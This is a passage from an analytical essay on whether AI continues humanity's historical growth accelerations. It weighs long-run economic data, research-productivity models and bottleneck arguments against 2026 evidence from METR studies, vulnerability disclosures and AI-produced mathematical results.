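Other radiocarbon studies do find surges. Garfinkel describes regional graphs with large, concentrated spikes followed by flat or falling population. Archaeologists often connect these spikes with intensive farming. Differences in timescale may explain some of the conflict, since Zahid and colleagues averaged over thousands of years and also found short-term swings more than ten times as fast as the long-run rate.

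Christiano doesn't trust radiocarbon counts for this purpose, because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind. For example, settled villagers with permanent hearths could leave more datable charcoal than the same number of wandering foragers, which would look like population growth just when farming began. He also suspects that researchers choose the date of "intensive agriculture" after seeing where the curve rises. Garfinkel himself gave about a one-in-three chance that the counts provide almost no evidence about which growth model is right.

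### East and West

Morris built separate indices of social development for the "West", which descends from the first farmers of the Middle East, and the "East", which descends from those of China. Each combines energy use, the size of the largest city, military capacity and information technology. Interpolating between his scores gives the approximate time each region took to double:

| Score | West reaches it | Time taken | East reaches it | Time taken |
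|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 14,000 BC | start | 14,000 BC | start |
| 8.7 | 5000 BC | 9,000 years | 3050 BC | 11,000 years |
| 17.4 | 2300 BC | 2,700 years | 1350 BC | 1,700 years |
| 34.9 | 120 BC | 2,200 years | AD 600 | 1,950 years |
| 69.8 | 1826 | 1,950 years | 1895 | 1,300 years |
| 139.5 | 1884 | 58 years | 1933 | 38 years |

Morris sees exponential growth with a rising exponent, and regards the period since 1800 as an extreme case of a trend thousands of years old. The doubling times only partly support this view. They fell sharply with farming, then stayed between 1,300 and 2,700 years for about five millennia before collapsing in the nineteenth century. Morris thinks his scores are probably within 10% of the truth, but at the premodern pace an error of that size can shift a date by more than 250 years, so the modest changes before 1800 could easily be noise.

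The reversals lasted centuries. The Western score fell from 43.3 in AD 100 to 28.5 in 700, and was still below its Roman peak in 1700. The Eastern score fell from 42.7 in 1200 to 36.5 in 1400 and took until the seventeenth century to recover. Many generations in either region could have lived without seeing any sign of an accelerating trend.

The Western score for information technology rises from 0.05 in 1500 to 0.14 in 1700, 3.19 in 1900 and 250 in 2000. This rise fits the sequence, but the scores rest on Morris's own judgments and measure how much technology people had, not how fast they were learning. Before 1800 they are also far too small to affect the total.

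Morris's indices for East and West are not independent histories, because the East's modern surge came after contact with the industrial West and is mostly the same surge spreading. Morris also tracks whichever part of each region was most developed, so the Western core moves from the Middle East to northern Europe and then North America. Pomeranz (2011) calls this geography "rather distinctive", since it puts the Middle East firmly in the West. Tracking the most developed area also makes progress look steadier than it was in any one place.

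The number of separate histories has been falling. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris describes tens of thousands of local experiments gradually merging into a single global one. He thinks societies recovered from past collapses partly because some areas always escaped them. A worldwide collapse would leave no such areas, so past recoveries are a poor guide to whether the long trend would survive one.

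### When a mechanism can replace repetition

Scientists can make good forecasts of things that have never happened. Astronomers expect the sun to swell into a red giant because they have tested the relevant physics in laboratories and on many other stars, and the sun's own past adds little to that evidence. A mechanism for accelerating progress could support a forecast in the same way if researchers had tested it on something other than the history it is meant to explain.

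Such a mechanism would have to predict where progress speeds up, how much it speeds up for a given change in the cause, and what would end the acceleration. Kremer's mechanism, that more people have more ideas, does reasonably well on some of these predictions. Larger isolated regions were more advanced, and growth stopped accelerating after extra output no longer led to more people.

Kremer's theory does worse at explaining differences between countries. Garfinkel points out that Britain industrialised first although China was similarly advanced and had something like 30 times as many people. South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of their history, and their population sizes can't explain that. He also offers a thought experiment, which he admits is a little unfair. If inventions get even slightly harder to find as technology improves, the theory implies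 that today's eight billion people, given only the tools of 10,000 BC, would soon progress faster than we do.

Kremer accepts that economic and political institutions can matter more than population over short periods or between countries, but expects these differences to average out over very long periods. That is a fair defence of his account of the past, but not much help in forecasting the next few decades, a period short enough for institutions to matter more.

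### Forecasting from base rates

Roodman defends using the long record anyway. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished an inside view, based on the details of a case, from an outside view, based on how similar cases turned out. A builder who expects to finish a bridge in two years should also ask how long other bridges took. Roodman thinks a reasonable inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. He offers his growth model, which explodes around 2047, as an outside view to weigh against that forecast.

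He thinks the conflict between the two, even if it doesn't show that we should favor the outside view, is useful because it exposes an assumption. Standard growth models produce steady growth only if economists build it in, whereas accelerating growth follows easily once output leads to more people, capital and technology. In a comment on Garfinkel's work, Roodman adds that giving his model even a tiny weight should raise our estimate of the chance of extreme outcomes. That seems a good reason to prepare for them, but it doesn't establish how large the weight should be.

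The outside view works for bridges because there are many other bridges to compare with. There are no other world economies, so Roodman compares ours with its own earlier stages. His simulated histories don't solve this problem, because every run uses numbers estimated from the one real history. They do show how much luck the model allows, since Garfinkel recalls that something like a quarter of the runs from 10,000 BC take off before AD 1. Christiano adds that the model treats successive doublings as independent, although one stagnant doubling probably makes another more likely, so the true range of outcomes should be wider than the model's.

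The answer also depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of world output. Suppose growth has jumped twice, with farming and industry, over 12,000 years. That is one jump every 6,000 years, which makes the chance of another in the next century less than 2%. World output doubled about 16 times over the same period, so there was also one jump every eight doublings. At today's pace a century contains about five doublings, which makes the chance nearly 50%. Christiano prefers to count doublings because he expects the wait for the next acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. This is plausible if output drives progress, but two jumps are far too few to show whether their timing follows years or doublings.

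More fundamentally, Garfinkel would be surprised if one equation with a few fixed numbers described the past 10,000 years, which look "really complex and heterogeneous". Biological evolution could have driven much of the growth of forager societies, so they may have differed from farming and industrial societies as much as those differ from each other. An equation fitted across all three may be averaging over different processes.

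Christiano answers that complexity doesn't favour a few sudden jumps, because many separate causes should change at different times and produce a fairly smooth curve unless something makes them change together. Garfinkel replies that they did change at roughly the same time around the Industrial Revolution, whatever the reason. Christiano also thinks that the more complicated history is, the less anyone can use it to rule out another acceleration. He is right, but that complexity makes it just as hard to use history to predict one.

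## Deciding whether AI is the next member of the sequence

Whether AI belongs in the sequence depends on what it adds to human thought. Writing and printing store and copy thoughts, but someone has to think them first. Ordinary software carries out steps that a programmer specified. It can multiply large numbers, but a person decides that the multiplication is worth doing. AI may take over some of the work of having ideas and deciding what is worth doing. If it does, there is more reason to expect it to speed up progress than there was with the earlier technologies, but their record is also a worse guide to its effects.

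### A library or extra researchers

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, place AI in the same series as language, writing and print. They argue that people should not think of large models, such as those behind chatbots, primarily as intelligent agents. A cultural technology helps people use what others have learned, and their examples include spoken language, pictures, print, film and internet search. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, reorganises information so that many people can coordinate. In a market, for example, a price condenses many details about production into one number, so buyers don't need to know those details.

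On this account, a language model compresses human writing in a comparable way, by estimating which words are likely to follow which. People can then search, summarise or rearrange that writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

This explains well where the models' abilities come from, but it is less convincing as a limit on what they can do. Farrell and colleagues think that people form new beliefs by acting on a changing world, whereas cultural technologies organise those beliefs and pass them on. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) says more bluntly that language models help people find known information "even though they are not innovators themselves". That judgment now looks wrong, because AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that people had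 failed to prove for decades. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers a subtler boundary, which is whether a model's words can refer to something independently of what human authors referred to. If they can, the model does more than transmit existing knowledge.

Shalizi, the statistician who said the Singularity had already happened, later developed the view with Farrell in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". They accept that AI belongs to a long series of upheavals, but they don't expect a takeoff.

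If they are right, we would learn little about the pace of progress by placing AI in the series, because there is only weak evidence that writing or printing led to a lasting increase in that pace. AI could change culture as much as print did without much changing how fast knowledge grows.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) instead treats AI as extra researchers. It measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. On this view, the closest historical parallel is population growth rather than print. Kremer's feedback between population and ideas broke down as birth rates fell, but AI could restore it because a richer economy can build more computers. AI would then belong in the long-run growth record, though not in the usual list of inventions.

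People can use the same model to look up information or to do research for them. Its effect on the pace of progress depends on how much of the work they still have to do themselves.

### When the thinker itself improves

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expects an AI's progress to rise sharply above the human trend. He reasons that human brains of essentially the same design produced all the technology we know of. People put the gains from farming, science and computing into more farms, laboratories and computers, but they couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could put its gains into faster hardware and better ways of thinking, which would help it make the next improvement.

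Yudkowsky illustrates this with a question he once asked Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart on which computing power kept doubling at the usual pace, even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why such computers wouldn't speed up the trend. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligence would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thought that faster engineers should make faster progress. If human engineers double computer speeds every 18 months, engineers who run on those computers should need nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half, and so on, so that all the doublings together take 36 months. He doesn't trust that figure but thinks the calculation contains an important hint.

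Yudkowsky's comparisons lie outside the usual sequence. He sees two earlier breaks in how fast complex things came into being, the origin of life and the arrival of human engineers. Natural selection needs about 768 generations to spread a mutation with a 3% advantage through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Yudkowsky also warns against predicting AI's future from the growth curve of whichever past event seems most like it, since different processes have followed very different curves.

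This makes his argument hard to combine with the argument from history. If AI resembles print, it fits the sequence, but print's record gives little reason to expect a large speed-up. A large speed-up is much more plausible if AI can redesign its own mind, but nothing since the origin of language is a precedent for that.

In reply, Hanson stresses the size of the world economy. As Yudkowsky describes the argument, noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed his description, the economy is already full of intelligent people reinvesting their gains, and it has grown roughly exponentially. One AI would make only a tiny share of the advances in computer science, so AI would improve mainly through everyone's work and growth would rise gradually. In their 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson also argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements that firms copy and trade, which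 makes it hard for one project to get far ahead.

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it, and that even the mediocre one would speed up research. He also doubts that the large gap between chimpanzees and humans shows that intelligence arrives in jumps. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities all the time.

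These are good reasons to expect a more gradual change than Yudkowsky does, spread over more companies, but not to expect a small one. Hanson himself calculated that an economy able to run copies of human minds on computers would double in months. All three men expect AI to speed up progress enormously, and disagree mostly about how suddenly it will happen and in how many places.

### How strongly progress feeds on itself

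Economists describe research with an equation that turns part of this dispute into a question about two numbers. If $A$ is the level of ideas or technology and $R$ is research effort, then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The power $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The power $\beta$ describes how quickly further progress gets harder as the level rises.

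When people do the research, effort depends mostly on how many people there are and how many of them work as researchers. If effort grows at a steady rate, technology ends up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. A single jump in effort therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then grew at its old pace. Progress would be much faster at first, but ideas would get harder to find sooner, and growth would drift back to its old rate, leaving a large gain in knowledge but no lasting speed-up.

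AI changes the growth equation if research effort increases with the level of technology. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, and suppose that doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then research effort $R$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the whole infinite series takes under eight years. With $\lambda = 0.8$, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows unless people keep adding computers. Small differences near such a threshold can have very large effects. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, enough to double the reaction every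 two minutes.

We can estimate $\lambda/\beta$ by dividing the past growth of a technology by the past growth of the research behind it. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures of 35% a year for the technology and 6.8% for the research give a ratio of about 5. For the US economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses values from Bloom and colleagues' research that imply a ratio of one third, and Roodman's illustrative figures imply one quarter. For AI software, a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought gave a central guess of about 1.2 and a range of roughly 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

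These ratios are also hard to compare, because they depend on the units. In Jones and Tonetti's model, 1% more ideas makes machines about 4% better at the tasks they do. Research effort can then grow much faster than the level of ideas, so an explosion is possible even with a ratio of one third, and it happens in one of their simulations. Nearly all the evidence also comes from human researchers who had more and more computing power for their experiments. If much of their progress came from that computing power, the data exaggerate what extra researchers would achieve without more of it.

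The chip figures do show that Yudkowsky's calculation holds up even if ideas get harder to find. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, his 36 months become about 42. A more serious problem is that computers need factories, and engineers who think twice as fast can't build a factory in half the time, because the concrete takes just as long to set.

### What one slow step does to the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 of those days' work 100 times as fast. The 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten days remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about nine times as fast. If AI does half the work instantly, the project still takes 50 days. In general, if a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

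$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | unlimited | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 90% | unlimited | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times |

Speeding up a step that is already fast soon stops helping, but extending AI to one more slow step can help a great deal. This is also a simpler explanation of the productivity paradox than long delays or mismeasurement. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, which is the kind of slow step Jones calls a "weak link".

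He adds, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without apparently changing America's long-run growth rate of 2%. Many of these inventions also automated some research work, for example through better instruments. That record is a good guide if AI automates only another portion of the work, but a much weaker one if AI could also choose the matrix.

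Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to the whole economy. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, this is the same as the simple rule for projects. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter. Software is about 2% of the economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19%. (Their draft rounds this to 18%.)

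The 19% figure doesn't account for what happens to the people whose work AI has taken over, who would be half of the workforce by pay. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would put the gain at about 48%, which is large but still a one-off rise in the level of output.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must always do 5% of tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night, even infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output less than fourfold.

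The historical pace in these simulations is very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement". In their baseline estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kinds of task. If businesses automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

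Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. The timing of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation sooner. History can't settle this disagreement because the dispute is about how soon AI will be able to do particular jobs.

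### When researchers can move to the slow steps

The simple rule assumes that nobody reacts to a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that can move its money to whatever AI can't yet do. Suppose the laboratory originally spends a third of its budget on machines. AI then takes over 90% of the human researchers' work, and machines become infinitely good at their tasks. The remaining human work originally accounted for about a fifteenth of all spending, so under the simple rule research would become 15 times as fast. But the laboratory can now also spend 15 times as much on that work, which makes research 225 times as fast.

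That figure depends on the model's assumptions that researchers are equally good at every task and that bottlenecks are moderately severe. A chemist whose calculations AI has taken over may not be much use in a hospital trial. But most of the extra capacity would come from existing researchers, so the effect doesn't depend only on unlimited hiring. If AI takes over only 25% of human research tasks, the same model gives at most a fourfold speed-up.

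The need for experiments can limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI takes over no further human tasks and can replace only half of the non-human inputs to research (the rest being things like telescopes, centrifuges and buildings), even infinitely good AI would speed up progress by only 44%. Benjamin Jones therefore expects mathematics and software to gain far more than drug development or particle physics.

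### Tests and objections

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing was about to make economic growth explode. He reasoned that consumers need goods that information can't replace, such as food, and that producing most things also takes labour, energy and materials. If information can easily replace those other inputs, the economy shifts towards its fastest-improving part and growth accelerates. If it can't, better computers eventually stop making a difference. In one simulation, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

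He applied six tests to American data that ended around 2015. Productivity growth wasn't rising, capital wasn't growing faster than output, and industries outside information technology showed no broad surge that the statistics might have missed. The evidence on how easily capital replaces labour was ambiguous. Two results were weakly positive, since capital was receiving a larger share of income and information capital was becoming a larger share of all capital. But if those trends continued, growth wouldn't reach 20% a year for about a century or more.

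The tests are good evidence that ordinary computing had not set off an explosion by 2015. They are weaker evidence about AI, for a reason Nordhaus himself gives. An airline that goes from two pilots per plane to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but going from one to none removes the limit pilots impose. Data from the first change can't show what the second would do.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five objections to the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks will slow the process, that resources and physical laws set limits, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.

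He compares ideas to fish in a pond, where the easiest are caught first and sending better anglers doesn't restock it. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. This is a strong objection to the assumption that each improvement is as easy as the last. But the research equation already includes this rising difficulty through $\beta$, and whether progress slows also depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

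One problem with his evidence on intelligence is that it depends on the units used. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But each additional 400 points of lead multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds.

Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process can speed up and the rest is a bottleneck that can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. That limit would rule out an explosion from a single round of improvements. But a tenfold speed-up would be one of the largest changes in history, and Benjamin Jones uses that figure as his threshold for transformative AI. Thorstad's case is much stronger against machines of unlimited intelligence than against AI as the next speed-up, and he says that the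 weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse also predict a roughly tenfold speed-up. They think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running it tenfold, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now.

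The research equation gives a way to check this. At 4% a year, human effort would grow about 50-fold over a century. To fit the same discoveries into a decade, with $\lambda = 1$, effort would have to be ten times as high at each stage, reaching about 500 times today's level by the end. If AI effort started equal to human effort and grew 25-fold a year, it would reach 500 times that amount in about two years. At fivefold a year, it would take less than four. This calculation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so that objection does little to weaken the forecast.

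Bottlenecks are a bigger threat to the forecast. The simple rule requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, and Benjamin Jones's more generous model requires machines that are infinitely good at about half of human research tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, and expect larger gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, than in fields where experiments are slow or expensive. So the forecast is more plausible for some fields than for the average across all of them.

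People's decisions would not speed up tenfold either. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, which compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on a reply to Khrushchev. They use the example to warn of bad decisions, but it also suggests that progress would slow wherever it had to wait for a regulator, a court or a vote.

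### How slowly steam and electricity spread

Crawford expects the transition to take decades, judging from earlier technologies. In Roots of Progress (2024), he begins with Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines. The first engines were heavy, burned enormous amounts of coal and produced a back-and-forth motion instead of turning a wheel. Factories took more than 50 years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a century to arrive. Two hundred years after Newcomen, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Railways even increased the demand for horses for a time, because horses were needed to carry goods from the station.

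Electric motors took about 50 years to transform factories. Owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. To gain more, they had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the building around the flow of work. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

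Crawford notes that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he guesses that AI will take decades. He still thinks sustained double-digit growth is possible by the end of that period. His guess extends a pattern from only two earlier cases. AI avoids one of the delays that held back steam, because people can use a new model on computers they already own. But they still have to reorganise around it, and the history of the electric motor suggests that reorganising can take longer than the invention itself.

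Research could change much sooner than the rest of the economy. AI companies can use a new model in their own work the day it is ready, without rebuilding farms or factories. A hospital first needs trials, approval and trained staff. Crawford's timescale of decades is therefore a more reasonable guess for hospitals and factories than for AI laboratories.

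## Measuring whether AI has already sped up research

If research at AI laboratories speeds up before work in hospitals and factories does, there should be some sign of it by now. People often treat how capable AI systems are, how fast research moves, and how fast the economy grows as the same thing. But models can get much better without researchers finishing more work, and researchers can finish more work for years before it affects output per hour. By December 2026, capability had risen very quickly, research had clearly sped up in a few fields, and growth in American output per hour looked ordinary.

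### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of capability, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes.

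In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, and about every four months towards the end of that period. Growth has therefore sped up, but most of that change had happened by early 2025.

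A steep rise in AI capabilities doesn't by itself show that research is faster, because the time saved also depends on how long it takes to check a model's work. Suppose a researcher gives a model 20 tasks that would each take her an hour, and it gets half right. If she needs half an hour to check each answer, she spends ten hours checking and ten hours redoing the failures, which saves no time. If a computer can check the answers instantly, she spends only the ten hours redoing failures, so the same model, with the same time horizon, doubles her speed.

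Models also do worse on work that is hard to check. METR asked some of them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Within a year, though, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

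### AI research at Anthropic

In AI research, better models are the product, so a steeper capability curve can be direct evidence of faster research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this in Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

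This is the most direct evidence so far that AI has raised the rate of research in any field, and METR's team had not expected so much acceleration. But outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate of "twice as fast" also depends on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Benchmarks are fairly good at ranking models, but the distance between two scores depends partly on how people built the scale. A scale stretched at the top would make recent progress look even faster. METR's time horizons, which use a different scale, show a much smaller change for public models, from doubling about every four months to doubling every 3.6 months. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clearer once Anthropic's unreleased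 models are included, and that results from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger. Research sped up even though the growth of computing power did not, which counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a problem later. He attributes some of the recent gains to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), which produced more progress for the same effort. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but says that whether progress would then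 keep accelerating "could go either way".

### Experiments on researchers

A randomised trial could measure AI's effect without relying on a capability index. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot of such a trial. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

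Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better researchers chose the better model. But everyone had AI help, so the trial measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the total effect of AI. The task also has an obvious score, the running time of the script, and AI should help most with that sort of work. A researcher who has to decide which question to study might gain much less.

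Comparisons with people who have no AI are getting harder to run, because participants hold back tasks they would hate to do unaided. Asking people how much AI speeds them up isn't a good substitute. In an earlier METR trial, run in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved too much since then for the 19% to be a useful estimate for today's tools, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to be careful with surveys.

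### The public record of discoveries

Another approach is to count discoveries and look for a bend in the curve, whoever or whatever made them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) did this in August with every data source its researchers could find. AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some mistakes probably remain. The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software:

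| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

The effect on security is harder to judge. Reports of serious flaws rose less than reports of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck recorded 45% more disclosed flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. Exploitation can lag disclosure by months or years, so that gap may narrow. Some of the surge may also be due to how much people now spend looking for flaws. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million of free model use for finding and fixing them.

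METR found no comparable change in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent acceleration. This is surprising, since such problems have clear scores and AI has already set records on some of them. One explanation is that AI companies keep their best methods secret. If so, public results would not include the research that METR found speeding up inside Anthropic.

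For mathematics, the August study reported only a probable acceleration. The number of new combinatorics papers per month roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Counting solutions to the large collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős has a different weakness. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of its entries changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. This makes the baseline so uncertain that even a large increase is hard to measure.

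### Famous problems in mathematics

The acceleration in mathematics became much easier to see in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts about 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

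djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts these results in historical perspective. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. At a yearly pace of 64, mathematics was resolving famous problems 16 times as fast as in its previous record year.

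Mentions measure attention, which favours old problems and fields that publish a lot. But this method is much better than the lists of historical milestones behind Kurzweil's charts, because nobody has to decide which solutions felt important. A different ranking also shows a large effect. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare pairs on significance, reach, fame and other qualities. Leech and his co-authors report that OpenAI's October release alone included results on 90 of the top 500. The models may share some biases about what matters, but it would be a strange coincidence if both rankings had picked out only easy problems.

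In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results are not mostly lucky counterexamples.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its problems are already stated precisely, it needs no slow experiments, and software such as Lean can check a complete proof line by line. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%, and used an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per result. About 42% of the October results came with full Lean proofs. A drug company couldn't work with a 9% success rate, because it would need an expensive trial to discover each failure. The ease of checking proofs also makes mathematics a poor guide to fields where checking is the slow part.

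The strongest objection to the count comes from mathematicians. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, accepted in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. In the past, people usually had to invent a new idea to settle a famous problem, and others then used that idea elsewhere. A proof that nobody understands could raise the count of solutions without adding much that anyone can build on.

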